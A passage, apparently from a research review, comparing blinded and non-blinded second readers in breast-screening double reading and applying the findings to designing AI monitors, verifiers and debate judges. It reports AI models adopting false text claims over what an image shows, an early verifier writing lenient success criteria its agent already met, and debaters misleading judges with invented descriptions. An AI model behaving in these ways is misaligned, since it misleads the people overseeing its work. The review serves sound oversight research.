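When the second reader was blinded to the first verdict, fewer women were recalled, and a larger share of those recalled had cancer. Sensitivity was practically the same. In the model, blinding lowered the odds of a final recall by 13% for a woman of average age who had attended before (odds ratio 0.869, credible interval 0.826 to 0.913). Blinding had no clear effect on the number of cancers found.

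The first readers' figures are a reason for caution. First readers decide before there is another verdict to see, yet they also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded. In relative terms, their recall rate was 4.9% lower and the final recall rate was 4.7% lower. The first readers' recalls were also more often correct. Differences between centres, such as more experienced staff or a different local population, could therefore explain the whole improvement in the raw figures. Cooper and colleagues also suggest as possible explanations that first readers may decide differently when they know a colleague will see their verdict, and that regular independent reading may train them.

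These explanations are hard to separate because 37 of the 43 centres almost always blinded the second reader or almost never did. The other six centres, with 179,573 women, used both methods, and their odds ratio for recall was similar, at 0.883. Comparing readings within these centres removes much of the difference between centres, although some readers may have chosen blinding more often than others. Cooper and colleagues recommend blinded reading for programmes with arbitration, but acknowledge that observational data cannot show that blinding caused the improvement.

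### Why a Dutch study found the opposite effect on recalls

Cooper and colleagues identified only one other direct comparison in a screening programme. It came from the south of the Netherlands, and Klompenhouwer and colleagues published the results in 2015. The Dutch programme recalled a woman if either reader wanted to. It switched between blinded and non-blinded reading every month, so differences between centres are less likely to explain the results than in England.

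Sensitivity was 83% with blinded reading and 76% without. Interval cancers fell with blinding from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 examinations. The recall rate rose from 2.9% to 3.3% of women screened and false alarms rose from 2.2% to 2.6%, while the share of recalled women who had cancer hardly changed. Blinding increased recalls in the Netherlands but was associated with fewer in England.

Much of the contrast comes from how the two programmes handled disagreement. In England, when a second reader copied a recall they would otherwise have disagreed with, the case usually skipped arbitration, which might have cancelled the recall. If the whole raw difference in agreement came from copying, about 2,200 of the 39,407 recalls by first readers in the non-blinded group skipped arbitration because of it. In the Netherlands, copying a recall made no difference because the first reader's vote was already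 enough for a recall.

Copying a "normal" verdict did matter under the Dutch rule, because it removed the one vote that could have led to a recall. The programme missed a cancer only when both readers missed it, so the joint miss rate was roughly one minus the programme's sensitivity. On the Dutch figures, it was about 17% with blinded reading and 24% with unblinded reading.

The rule does not explain everything, however. The Dutch result implies that second readers deferred to "normal" verdicts, unless first readers changed their own behaviour, while the English second readers apparently did not defer. This may be partly because disagreeing had different consequences. A Dutch reader who overruled a colleague's "normal" sent the woman straight for further tests, while an English reader only sent the case to arbitration. Neither study tested this explanation, but a later Dutch projection that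 added arbitration was closer to the English pattern.

For AI monitors, this suggests that the harm from showing the first verdict depends on what happens after a disagreement. Suppose an AI system reports whether a scan is abnormal, and any disagreement goes to a radiologist. If the monitor goes along with a false alarm or an omission, the error doesn't reach the radiologist.

### People who see an AI's verdict

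A visible verdict can have a much larger effect in experiments where researchers control whether it is right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave readers a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

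| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected readers. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls these results the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it, but warns against applying the figures directly to clinical practice because the AI was simulated. The results also compare right advice with wrong advice, so they do not show how the radiologists would have graded the same 12 mammograms without advice.

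In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery) on brain scans with and without AI marks. Of the scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated 63% unremarkable without the marks and only 23% with them. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

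An AI system can also mislead readers by marking nothing. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten NHS screening readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI system. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. On these, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed that they fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often with the AI, 0.44 times per second against 0.47. They seem to have treated the lack of a mark as reassurance, which the English second readers did not do with a colleague's "normal" verdict.

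The same readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the AI on 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, so they did not simply follow its false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes one of these mammograms, on which the AI showed three marks with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it when unaided, but only two did with the AI. The system displayed any region that scored at least 10%, so readers may have taken a low score as a sign that the region was probably harmless.

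Every reader worked unaided first, so a general tendency to recall fewer women in the second round could also explain the lower sensitivity and higher specificity, without any influence from the AI. The AI was also wrong on nearly half of the cases, far more often than a usable system would be.

AI support can improve reading overall when the advice is usually good. *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, a report from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI support, the radiologists were more accurate overall and spent more time looking at regions that contained lesions, although there was no evidence of a change in average sensitivity or specificity. Average accuracy can rise even when the AI causes some errors, if its correct advice prevents more of them.

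### Second readers who resist the first verdict

Most of these experiments treat the AI as an aid to a single reader. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to oversight in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Four radiologists acted as second readers on mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw marks made by either an AI system or one of five other radiologists, and could keep the marks, remove them or add new ones. In a random half of the cases, they also learned whether the marks came from the AI or from a person.

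In 1,760 second readings, the radiologists found the cancer in 20 of the 52 cases where the first reader had missed it, and cancelled 193 of 394 false alarms. They also added 55 false alarms. Of the 316 cancers that the first reader had marked correctly, they dismissed 13, all of which the AI had marked.

When first readings were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made the first reading. Most of this difference came from second readers cancelling the AI's false alarms. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the marks came from the AI, and in 13.6% when they did not. Sossavi and colleagues had told them beforehand how accurate the AI was and where it commonly failed, which may have made them more alert.

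The second readers cancelled 63% of the AI's false alarms on coarse calcifications, which are usually easy to recognise as benign, but only 21% of those on benign masses. A second reader may therefore reject a wrong verdict when the image clearly contradicts it, but accept one that looks plausible. Because every second reader saw the first reading, the study cannot show how many more errors they would have caught without seeing it. The large share of cancers in the study may have made them more watchful than they would be in routine screening.

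### Correction or deference?

A second reader who changes an answer to match the first verdict may be correcting a mistake or merely deferring. The two are hard to tell apart in the human labels that Rosset and colleagues collected to test their verifier for computer-using agents. At least two annotators judged each of 106 agent runs. They first saw the task, the success criteria and the run, and decided whether the run had succeeded. They then saw the verifier's verdict and scores, and said whether they agreed.

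The annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgements, or 16.6%. In 31 cases they changed a success to a failure after learning that the verifier had judged the run a failure. In two cases they changed their judgement to agree with the verifier that a run had succeeded, and in one case they went against the verifier.

Rosset and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which has the same form as Goel and colleagues' κₚ and also counts only agreement beyond chance. Kappa between the verifier and the human labels rose from 0.39 to 0.63. The two agreed on 91% of runs, up from 79%, so more than half of the disagreements disappeared.

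Rosset and colleagues interpret the changes as corrections, in which the verifier's reasoning helped annotators notice failures they had missed. One annotator's comments support this for at least some runs. In one task, an agent was asked to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator at first trusted the result because the agent had applied the right search filters, but the verifier identified a cheaper car in the filtered list. In another, an agent listed the services available at UPS collection points. After reading the verifier's objection, the annotator went back to the screenshots and found that none of them showed those services. In both cases, anyone could check the evidence in the record of the run.

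These examples come from a single annotator, and nobody re-judged the changed labels without knowing the verifier's verdict. In the second stage, people were also asked directly whether they agreed with the verifier, which may have encouraged them to say yes.

Agreement between the annotators is inconclusive. It rose only slightly, from 79.6% to 82.5% of runs, while their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Nearly all the changes were from success to failure, which made the labels more one-sided and so raised chance agreement, from about 53% to 63% as calculated from these figures.

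Even a rise in accuracy would not rule out deference. Consider cases in which two readers disagree on a yes-or-no question, so that exactly one of them is right. Let p be the share in which the visible verdict is right. The person who sees it adopts it with probability a when it is right and b when it is wrong. That person's accuracy on these cases then changes by

p·a − (1 − p)·b.

A second reader who checks the evidence well has a high a and a low b, while one who merely defers has a equal to b. For the reader who defers, the change in accuracy is (2p − 1)a, which is positive whenever the visible verdict is right in more than half of the disagreements. In that case, deferring raises accuracy without any checking.

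For oversight, b matters most. Suppose an AI system is right in 70 of its 100 disagreements with a second reader, and the second reader switches to the system's answer half the time, whatever the evidence. The second reader gains 35 correct answers and loses 15, so accuracy improves. But in those 15 cases, half of the 30 in which the system was wrong, the second reader had caught the system's error and then accepted it.

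To estimate b, researchers would have to show annotators some verdicts known to be wrong, as Dratsch and colleagues did with radiologists. Rosset and colleagues showed only the verifier's real verdicts. Their annotators kept more than 80% of their judgements, but in most of those cases there was probably no disagreement to resolve.

The order of the two stages also affects how the verifier compares with other verifiers. On these 106 runs, Rosset and colleagues scored all the verifiers against the second-stage labels, which annotators gave after seeing the verdicts of only one of them. This favours that verifier if the annotators changed any labels out of deference to it. Their verifier also led on a separate set of 140 runs labelled by in-house experts, so its advantage does not come entirely from the revised labels.

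### Text that sways what models report seeing

Text placed beside an image can change what a vision-language model reports seeing. Lai and Huang (2026) call this contextual sycophancy in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*. They gave six models 499 images of scenes that conflict with common sense, each with a question and a false sentence supporting the answer common sense would suggest. A control set used 499 ordinary photographs.

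They compared several ways of presenting the sentence. In the simplest, the model received the image, the question and the sentence together. In a two-stage version, the model first acted as a "witness" and described what the image showed, and a second call, the "arbiter", answered the question from the witness's description and the sentence. Writing V for the image, Q for the question and C for the sentence, the blinded version is

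W = witness(V, Q), then A = arbiter(Q, C, W),

where W is the description and A the final answer. In the non-blinded version, the witness also received C. The instructions told the arbiter to prefer a confident witness over a sentence that contradicted it.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the strange images when the sentence was false.

| Model | No sentence | Everything together | Two stages, witness sees sentence | Two stages, witness blinded |
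|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 7.9 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 56.3 | 66.7 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7 | 41.7 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 52.3 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1 | 49.3 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2 | 77.8 | 64.5 | 68.0 |

GPT-5.1 was the most easily misled. It adopted the false claim in 92% of cases when given everything together, but in only 8% with the blinded witness. The last two columns both show two-stage arrangements, so comparing them isolates the effect of blinding. Blinding the witness raised GPT-5.1's score by 20.5 percentage points and the scores of four other models by between about 3 and 8, but lowered Kimi-K2.5's by about 5. Much of the improvement over the simplest arrangement came from splitting the task in two.

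Five of the six models did better with even a false sentence than with no sentence. Lai and Huang suggest that text can help some models work out what an unusual image shows. Qwen3-Instruct did best when it received everything together. Splitting the task in two lowered its accuracy, and blinding the witness recovered only a little of the loss. True sentences lowered the accuracy of three models by 8 to 14 points, although nobody had separately checked that all of these sentences were true.

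The results also depended on how the false sentences were written. When another model rewrote them for 100 of the images, GPT-5.1 scored 68% with everything together, compared with 7.9% on the main set. GPT-5.1 still did better with the blinded version, at 85%, but the other three models tested on this set did best with everything together. The two-stage arrangement with a blinded witness is therefore not always better, and a developer would have to test it with their own monitor and the kind of text that monitor will receive.

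A monitor faces a similar situation when it receives an image with another model's report on it. But Lai and Huang used single sentences written to mislead, and their models answered questions instead of judging someone else's answer. None of the studies described here directly compares blinded and unblinded AI monitors of image-based outputs. The case for blinding such monitors is an inference from studies of human readers and from experiments on text accompanying images.

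An AI verifier built by Rosset and colleagues offers a hint. In an early version, a single model call both wrote the criteria for success and scored the run. It tended to write lenient criteria that the agent had already met. Rosset and colleagues solved this by having the model write the criteria from the task alone, before it saw the run.

### Reading first, then seeing the verdict

A compromise is to have the second reader commit to an answer before seeing the first verdict. It receives the image and the question, then records its answer, where in the image the evidence lies, and how certain it is. If the first verdict differs, the second reader goes back to the disputed part of the image, and the system keeps both the original and the revised answer.

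In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), an interview study about chest X-rays, several radiologists said they read the image and form a preliminary diagnosis before consulting the AI, then return to the image to compare. One likened it to "a spot-the-difference game".

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the timing of AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's conclusions together with the image. The other recorded provisional answers first, then saw the AI's conclusions and could revise their answers.

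Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their provisional answers and found the AI less useful. They took no longer to finish, despite the extra step. For critical or life-threatening findings, the order made little difference.

Radiologists who followed the AI more closely did only marginally better than the others, even though the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, because they also followed its mistakes. Answering first protects readers from bad advice but also makes them less receptive to good advice. Fogliato and colleagues cite psychological research on why people resist reversing a decision. One reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

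According to Fogliato and colleagues, earlier experiments with non-experts had mixed results. One found that people relied less on wrong advice if they answered before seeing it, while another found that the order made no difference. The X-rays in their own study were chosen to be difficult. The answer key was based on the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists who often disagreed, so some of the "errors" were matters of opinion.

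A second reader's reluctance to revise does less harm in oversight than in diagnosis. A radiologist working alone with an AI has to reach a final answer, and ignoring good advice makes that answer worse. In oversight, the second reader only has to show that two readings differ, and someone else can settle the case. The procedure should therefore count the original disagreement as a flag even if the second reader later agrees with the first verdict. Otherwise the second stage could bring back the deference that the first stage was meant to prevent.

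The reasons for a revision are also worth recording. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists graded mammograms and then reassessed them with the AI's output. When they changed a grade, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as they cited greater trust in the AI. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited greater trust in the AI. An overlooked finding can be checked against the image, but trust in the AI adds no evidence about the case. Readers may not know exactly why they changed their minds, but recording their reasons would at least separate the revisions for which they cite something in the image from those for which they don't.

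A developer can enforce the order more strictly with an AI monitor than with a person. One model call can receive only the image and the question, and the system can store its answer before a second call receives the first reader's verdict. Lai and Huang's arbiter never received the image, so it could not check it when the description and the sentence conflicted. Giving the second call the image as well would let it check, although the text might then influence how it reads the image.

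Comparing the two readings is simple when the question has a short answer, such as a height on a growth chart. A radiology report may contain many statements, and a blinded reader may not think to comment on all of them. The blinded reading can still reveal omissions, such as a collapsed lung that the report leaves out. But if the report mentions a small fracture and the second reader doesn't, the comparison doesn't show whether the second reader ruled it out or never looked for it. Checking that statement requires looking at the image again with the report in view.

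For a computer-using agent, the first verdict is often its own message that the task is complete. A monitor can describe what the final screenshots and saved files show before it reads that message. It still needs the user's instructions from the start, because they determine what it should look for.

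## Who decides when two readers disagree

Blinding makes readers disagree more often, so a programme that uses it depends more on its rule for settling disagreements. In the Dutch comparison of blinded and non-blinded reading, the two radiologists had disagreed about 57% of recalls with blinding and 29% without it.

A programme can recall a woman if either reader wants to, or only if both do. It can also ask the two readers to discuss the case until they agree, or let a third reader decide. Suppose two readers examine 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a disease. Each reader misses 20% of the diseased scans and flags 10% of the healthy ones, and their errors are independent. Of the 100 diseased scans, both readers miss 4 and they disagree on 32. Of the 900 healthy scans, both flag 9 and they disagree on 162.

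| Rule | Diseased scans missed | Healthy scans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reader alone | 20 | 90 |
| Flag if either reader does | 4 | 171 |
| Flag only if both readers do | 36 | 9 |
| Consensus, right in three quarters of disagreements | 12 | about 50 |
| Third reader, as accurate as the other two | about 10 | about 25 |

These rules differ only in what happens to the disputed scans. Let N be the number of diseased scans that both readers miss and D the number on which they disagree. Let A be the number of healthy scans that both flag and E the number on which they disagree. If the rule upholds a share s of the disputed diseased scans and dismisses a share t of the disputed healthy ones, then

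misses = N + (1 − s)D,

false alarms = A + (1 − t)E.

If one reader's vote is enough to flag an output, every output the readers disagree on is flagged, including all the faulty ones (s = 1) and all the sound ones (t = 0). If both votes are required, none of these outputs is flagged, so the sound ones are cleared (t = 1) but the faulty ones are missed (s = 0). An arbiter is useful to the extent that it flags a high share of the faulty outputs while clearing a high share of the sound ones.

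No arbiter can reduce N, because a case that both readers miss never reaches arbitration. Under all of these rules, the overall miss rate is therefore at least as high as the joint miss rate. A programme can reduce A by reviewing recalls on which both readers agree. Some English services do this, according to the NHS's *Arbitration guidance*. The European Commission's reviewers found no published studies of the practice.

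The example probably overstates the third reader's accuracy. Disputed scans tend to be difficult, so a reader who catches 80% of diseased scans overall is likely to catch a smaller share of the disputed ones. Consensus requires no third reader, but its result depends on which reader gives way. If the more confident reader usually prevails, discussion helps only to the extent that the more confident reader is more likely to be right.

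### Arbitration in England and the Netherlands

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2018) used a year of records from 33 English centres, covering 805,206 women. The first reader wanted to recall 38,295 women (4.76%), and at least one reader wanted to recall 49,857 (6.19%). After arbitration, the centres recalled 32,863 (4.08%). Eleven centres used a third reader and 22 used consensus, according to AuntMinnie's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening*.

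Arbitration cancelled about a third of the recalls that at least one reader had wanted, leaving 14% fewer recalls than the first reader alone had wanted. Only the second reader had flagged 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers the programme found. Like the extra cancers in the Dutch programme, these were often at an early stage. Of those with a recorded type, 30.5% had not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the other cancers.

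The totals leave out any cancers among the nearly 17,000 women who had at least one vote for recall but went back to routine screening. Such a cancer does not count among the 7,055, even if the first reader working alone would have recalled the woman and found it. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011), an audit of 5,635 arbitrated cases from Coventry, Solihull and Warwickshire, has the same gap. The third readers recalled 1,519 women, 128 of whom had cancer, but Garnett left the outcomes of the other 4,116 cases for a future audit.

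The Dutch programme can fill this gap because it recalled women if either reader voted to. Every disputed case led to further tests, so researchers know which were cancers. They took 84,927 mammograms from the blinded and non-blinded periods and asked a third radiologist to decide the disputed cases retrospectively. In a second analysis, *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues applied arbitration only where a single reader had wanted the recall and had rated the lesion as low suspicion.

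| Reading and rule | Recall rate | Cancers found per 1,000 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded, recall on either vote | 3.4% | 7.5 | 83.2% |
| Blinded, low-suspicion disagreements arbitrated | 2.8% | 7.3 | 81.2% |
| Blinded, all disagreements arbitrated | 2.2% | 6.8 | 76.0% |
| Not blinded, recall on either vote | 2.8% | 6.6 | 76.0% |
| Not blinded, low-suspicion disagreements arbitrated | 2.5% | 6.5 | 74.6% |
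| Not blinded, all disagreements arbitrated | 2.3% | 6.3 | 72.7% |

With blinded reading, arbitrating every disagreement would have cut recalls by about a third, as in England, but would also have dismissed about 0.7 cancers per 1,000 women. At these rounded rates, roughly 16 healthy women would have been spared a recall for each cancer dismissed. The researchers considered the loss of sensitivity too high and advised against arbitrating every disagreement in blinded reading.

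Blinded reading with full arbitration and non-blinded reading without arbitration have the same sensitivity, 76.0%, but the recall rate is 2.2% for the first and 2.8% for the second. A second reader who defers to a colleague's "normal" verdict also, in effect, removes disputed cases, but less selectively than a third reader who looks at each one.

Arbitrating only the low-suspicion disagreements gives a better trade-off, sparing roughly 30 healthy women a recall for each cancer dismissed. Only about 7% of low-suspicion recalls turned out to be cancer, so there were fewer cancers to dismiss. The fall in sensitivity was not statistically significant, but the estimated loss is still about nine cancers in the blinded group. In all these projections, the third radiologist knew that no woman's care depended on the decision, which may have made it easier to dismiss a case.

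Other programmes have reached different conclusions about whether arbitration causes cancers to be missed. Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004), in *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands*, warned that a panel may dismiss lesions that later prove malignant. But AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* reports that consensus review in Ireland reduced recalls without affecting cancer detection. The risk evidently depends on who arbitrates and which cases reach them.

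A developer of AI monitors could copy the selective rule by letting strong flags stand and sending only weak, disputed ones to an arbiter. This would work only if the monitor's stated level of suspicion were informative, as the radiologists' ratings were.

### When human arbiters overrule an AI

An AI second reader can flag cancers that people do not yet see, but the people who arbitrate still have to agree. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mammograms from 50,000 women at two NHS centres in London. One arm used the original decisions of the two human readers. The other kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader with an AI system from Google.

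Pairs drawn from 22 accredited readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases across the two arms. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every case that either reader had recalled. The arbiters examined the current mammograms and any earlier ones before they saw the previous opinions. The AI's opinions consisted of boxes drawn on the images, without a score or a description of the suspected lesion.

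Warren and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next screening round three years later, which is why overall sensitivity was only 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two human readers. Specificity was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% with two human readers. The AI arm was no worse than the human arm on either measure by the study's preset standard.

The similar totals conceal a large loss during arbitration. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

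| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Two human readers: flagged by at least one | Left after arbitration | Human and AI: flagged by at least one | Left after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screens | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screen | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |

Before arbitration, the human reader and the AI had together flagged 124 of the later cancers, compared with 51 for the two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 31 and 21. Arbitration reduced the human-AI pair's lead from 73 cancers to 10 and removed most of the chance to find cancers earlier.

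The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. Of these cancers, 13 were found at the original screen, 28 between screens and 52 at the next screen. The arbiters also dismissed 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, so they were right about 96% of the time when they overruled it.

Yet about 3.9% of the women in these 2,400 overruled cases had a cancer diagnosed within 39 months, compared with roughly 0.6% of women whom neither the first reader nor the AI had flagged. That is still well below the 20% among women whom the arbiters recalled, so dismissing these cases was reasonable if the only alternative was a full recall. Warren and colleagues mention intermediate options for other uses of the AI, such as earlier follow-up or additional imaging.

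The AI often flagged women who had cancer but marked the wrong place on their images. Experts had marked where the cancer was for 84 of the 93 women. The AI marked the cancer correctly in 44 of these cases, though in 20 of those 44 it also marked at least one other area. In another four, it found one cancer and misplaced or missed another. In the remaining 36, none of its boxes was in the right place, so an arbiter who checked the boxes would have found no cancer in them.

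Earlier mammograms may also have led arbiters to overrule the AI. Three quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with about half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. The arbiters knew that the AI did not analyse earlier images, so they had a reason to dismiss an area it had marked if that area looked the same as it had three years before. Warren and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation, and also that extra boxes may have distracted the arbiters. The overruled cancers had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

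ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, also suggests that people discount an AI's flags. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, consensus meetings recalled 360 of 629 women flagged by two radiologists (57%) but 244 of 632 flagged by one radiologist and the AI (39%). Of the women recalled, 2.5% in the first group and 25% in the second had cancer.

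A stricter standard for AI flags would by itself raise the share of recalls that turn out to be cancer, but it can't explain the whole difference. The meetings led to the detection of about 61 cancers among the 632 women flagged by a radiologist and the AI, and about 9 among the 629 flagged by two radiologists. The second group presumably excludes women whom the AI also flagged, which would explain why it contained so few cancers.

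An AI second reader also changes the arbiters' workload. In the London study, it halved the number of human screen readings, although 8.7% of the women had images it could not process and would still need two human readers. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the other. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% and 44%, assuming one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings.

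A programme's recall rate depends on the same settings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, pooled six comparisons and found no clear overall effect of AI on recalls (ratio 0.95, confidence interval 0.81 to 1.12). Recalls fell by 20% in a Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. The review attributes such differences to the threshold programmes choose and how they handle disagreements, rather than to the algorithm.

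### Crediting a finding that is hard to see

Some cancers that arbiters dismiss are faintly visible on the mammogram, while others leave no sign that a person can find. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) asked radiologists to review the screening mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw no abnormality in 82 of the women (69%). In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, which used three-dimensional mammography, radiologists classed 19 of 46 interval cancers as invisible even in review. The AI marked the correct place in 16 of the 46 and a wrong one in 11.

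An arbiter judging a faint sign needs to know exactly what to look for. Warren and colleagues suggest that the AI should show the type of lesion and its confidence for each marked area, use earlier images, and produce fewer false marks. They also suggest telling readers how the AI's past predictions turned out. In their survey, 15 of 21 readers said they only "somewhat trusted" the AI at the end of the study, and only one of the 22 readers had used such a tool before.

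If there is no visible sign, the arbiter needs evidence from outside the image, such as an ultrasound scan or the AI's track record in similar cases. If, for example, 4% of past cases with the same AI score and no visible abnormality turned out to be cancer, the arbiter could act on that risk without confirming the finding by eye. To compile such a record, a programme must follow up the cases its arbiters dismiss.

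The same reasoning can apply to AI monitors, although the evidence comes from mammography. A monitor that objects to a value in a chart report should give the arbiter its own reading and an enlarged view of the relevant curve and axis. The 36 cancers with misplaced boxes are also a reason to keep a monitor's verdict separate from its explanation, because an error in the explanation does not show that the first reader's output is right.

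### Debate before a judge who cannot see the image

An AI arbiter can decide between two readings by comparing the arguments for each. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weaker judge to supervise stronger models, reasoning that the judge may be able to recognise the better argument even if it can't find the answer alone.

In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) tested debate on questions about images. The debaters were four open vision-language models of about seven billion parameters each. The judge was a larger language model that accepts only text, so it had no access to the images.

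Each pair of models answered the same questions and debated only those on which their answers differed. Each model defended its own answer, whereas in some earlier studies researchers assigned models a side. Both described the image for the judge and then argued for two rounds. The judge listed the factual claims in each argument and scored them for relevance, plausibility and detail. It also checked whether each debater's claims were consistent with that debater's description. On multiple-choice questions, it could reject both answers.

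The questions came from MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about perception and reasoning; MathVista, which tests mathematics with images; and MMMU, the college-level set mentioned earlier. For comparison, Adhikari and Lapata also tested "consultancy", in which a single model tries to convince the judge, who asks it questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on questions where each model disagreed with a partner.

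| Debater | Its own answer | Judge after debate | Judge after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 60.5 | 59.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 58.6 | 55.3 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 58.7 | 51.7 |
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 59.3 | 46.5 |

The large gains for the weaker models come partly from having a stronger opponent, since the judge could prefer the opponent's answer. The result for Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest of the four, is a better measure of what debate adds. Its answers were right 55.0% of the time, and the judge improved on this by 5.5 points. When the two debaters were very unequal, as when Qwen2.5-VL faced Molmo-O on MME, both debate and consultancy made the results worse.

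On average, each debater was right in about 42% of their disagreements. Two different answers cannot both be right, so one of the two debaters had the correct answer in roughly 84% of cases, if every pairing counts equally. The judge was right in about 59% of cases, so it chose the correct answer about 70% of the time when a debater had offered it, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Facing an opponent also made it harder for a model to convince the judge of a wrong answer. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge much more often than it was right. In debate, models convinced the judge roughly as often as they were right. This is a reason for a monitor not to let the first reader defend its report unopposed.

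A judge without the image can notice that a debater has contradicted itself or failed to support its conclusion. But if both debaters misread a height on the growth chart in the same way, their answers match and no debate takes place. Even if they disagree about something else, such as whether that height is above average, the judge sees the same misread value in both descriptions and has no reason to question it. The error rate of the arrangement therefore can't be lower than the share of questions on which both debaters give the same wrong answer, however good the judge is.

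The judge can also go wrong when only one debater has misread the image. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model can mislead the judge with an invented description, and they suggest giving the judge partial access to the image. Their debaters were small models that have since been surpassed, so the percentages may not hold for newer models, but the limit set by errors the debaters share does not depend on model size.

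### Debating with evidence from the image

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared three forms of debate on text and image questions, using nine models, most of them small. Debates in which models shared and revised their answers generally did better than those in which one model had to oppose the other. This adversarial form often did worse than a single model working alone. With one text model, it averaged 38.2% correct, compared with 51.0% when the model answered directly.

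Li and colleagues observed that the debaters tended to reinforce each other's mistakes, and that extra rounds of debate brought little benefit. The model giving the final answer also often overlooked valid reasoning already in the debate, much as the arbiter in London rejected the AI's early cancer flags even though they were correct.

One remedy is to bring in new evidence when the debating models disagree. *DART* (2025) does this with specialised visual tools. It finds where the models' answers and reasoning conflict, chooses tools that can settle those points, and scores each answer by how well it agrees with the tools' results.

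Debaters can also exchange parts of the image. *AIM* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) tested several forms of exchange on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. Models were right 68.9% of the time when they exchanged only text, 71.2% when they exchanged only image regions, and 77.6% when they exchanged both. Accuracy dropped substantially when models sent just the coordinates of a region, because coordinates do not show what the region contains.

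Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Before Agreeing*, used image regions to decide which answers to trust. In a pilot study, three vision-language models answered 300 questions and drew boxes around the parts of the image that supported their answers.

| Models' answers | Boxes | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | In the same places | 107 | 86% |
| All the same | In different places | 85 | 78% |
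| Different | In different places | 108 | 53% |

Agreement was a strong sign that the answer was right. The added value of matching boxes is less certain, because a difference between 86% and 78% could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. The models were also wrong on 15 of the 107 questions where both their answers and boxes matched, so two models can make the same error about the same part of an image.

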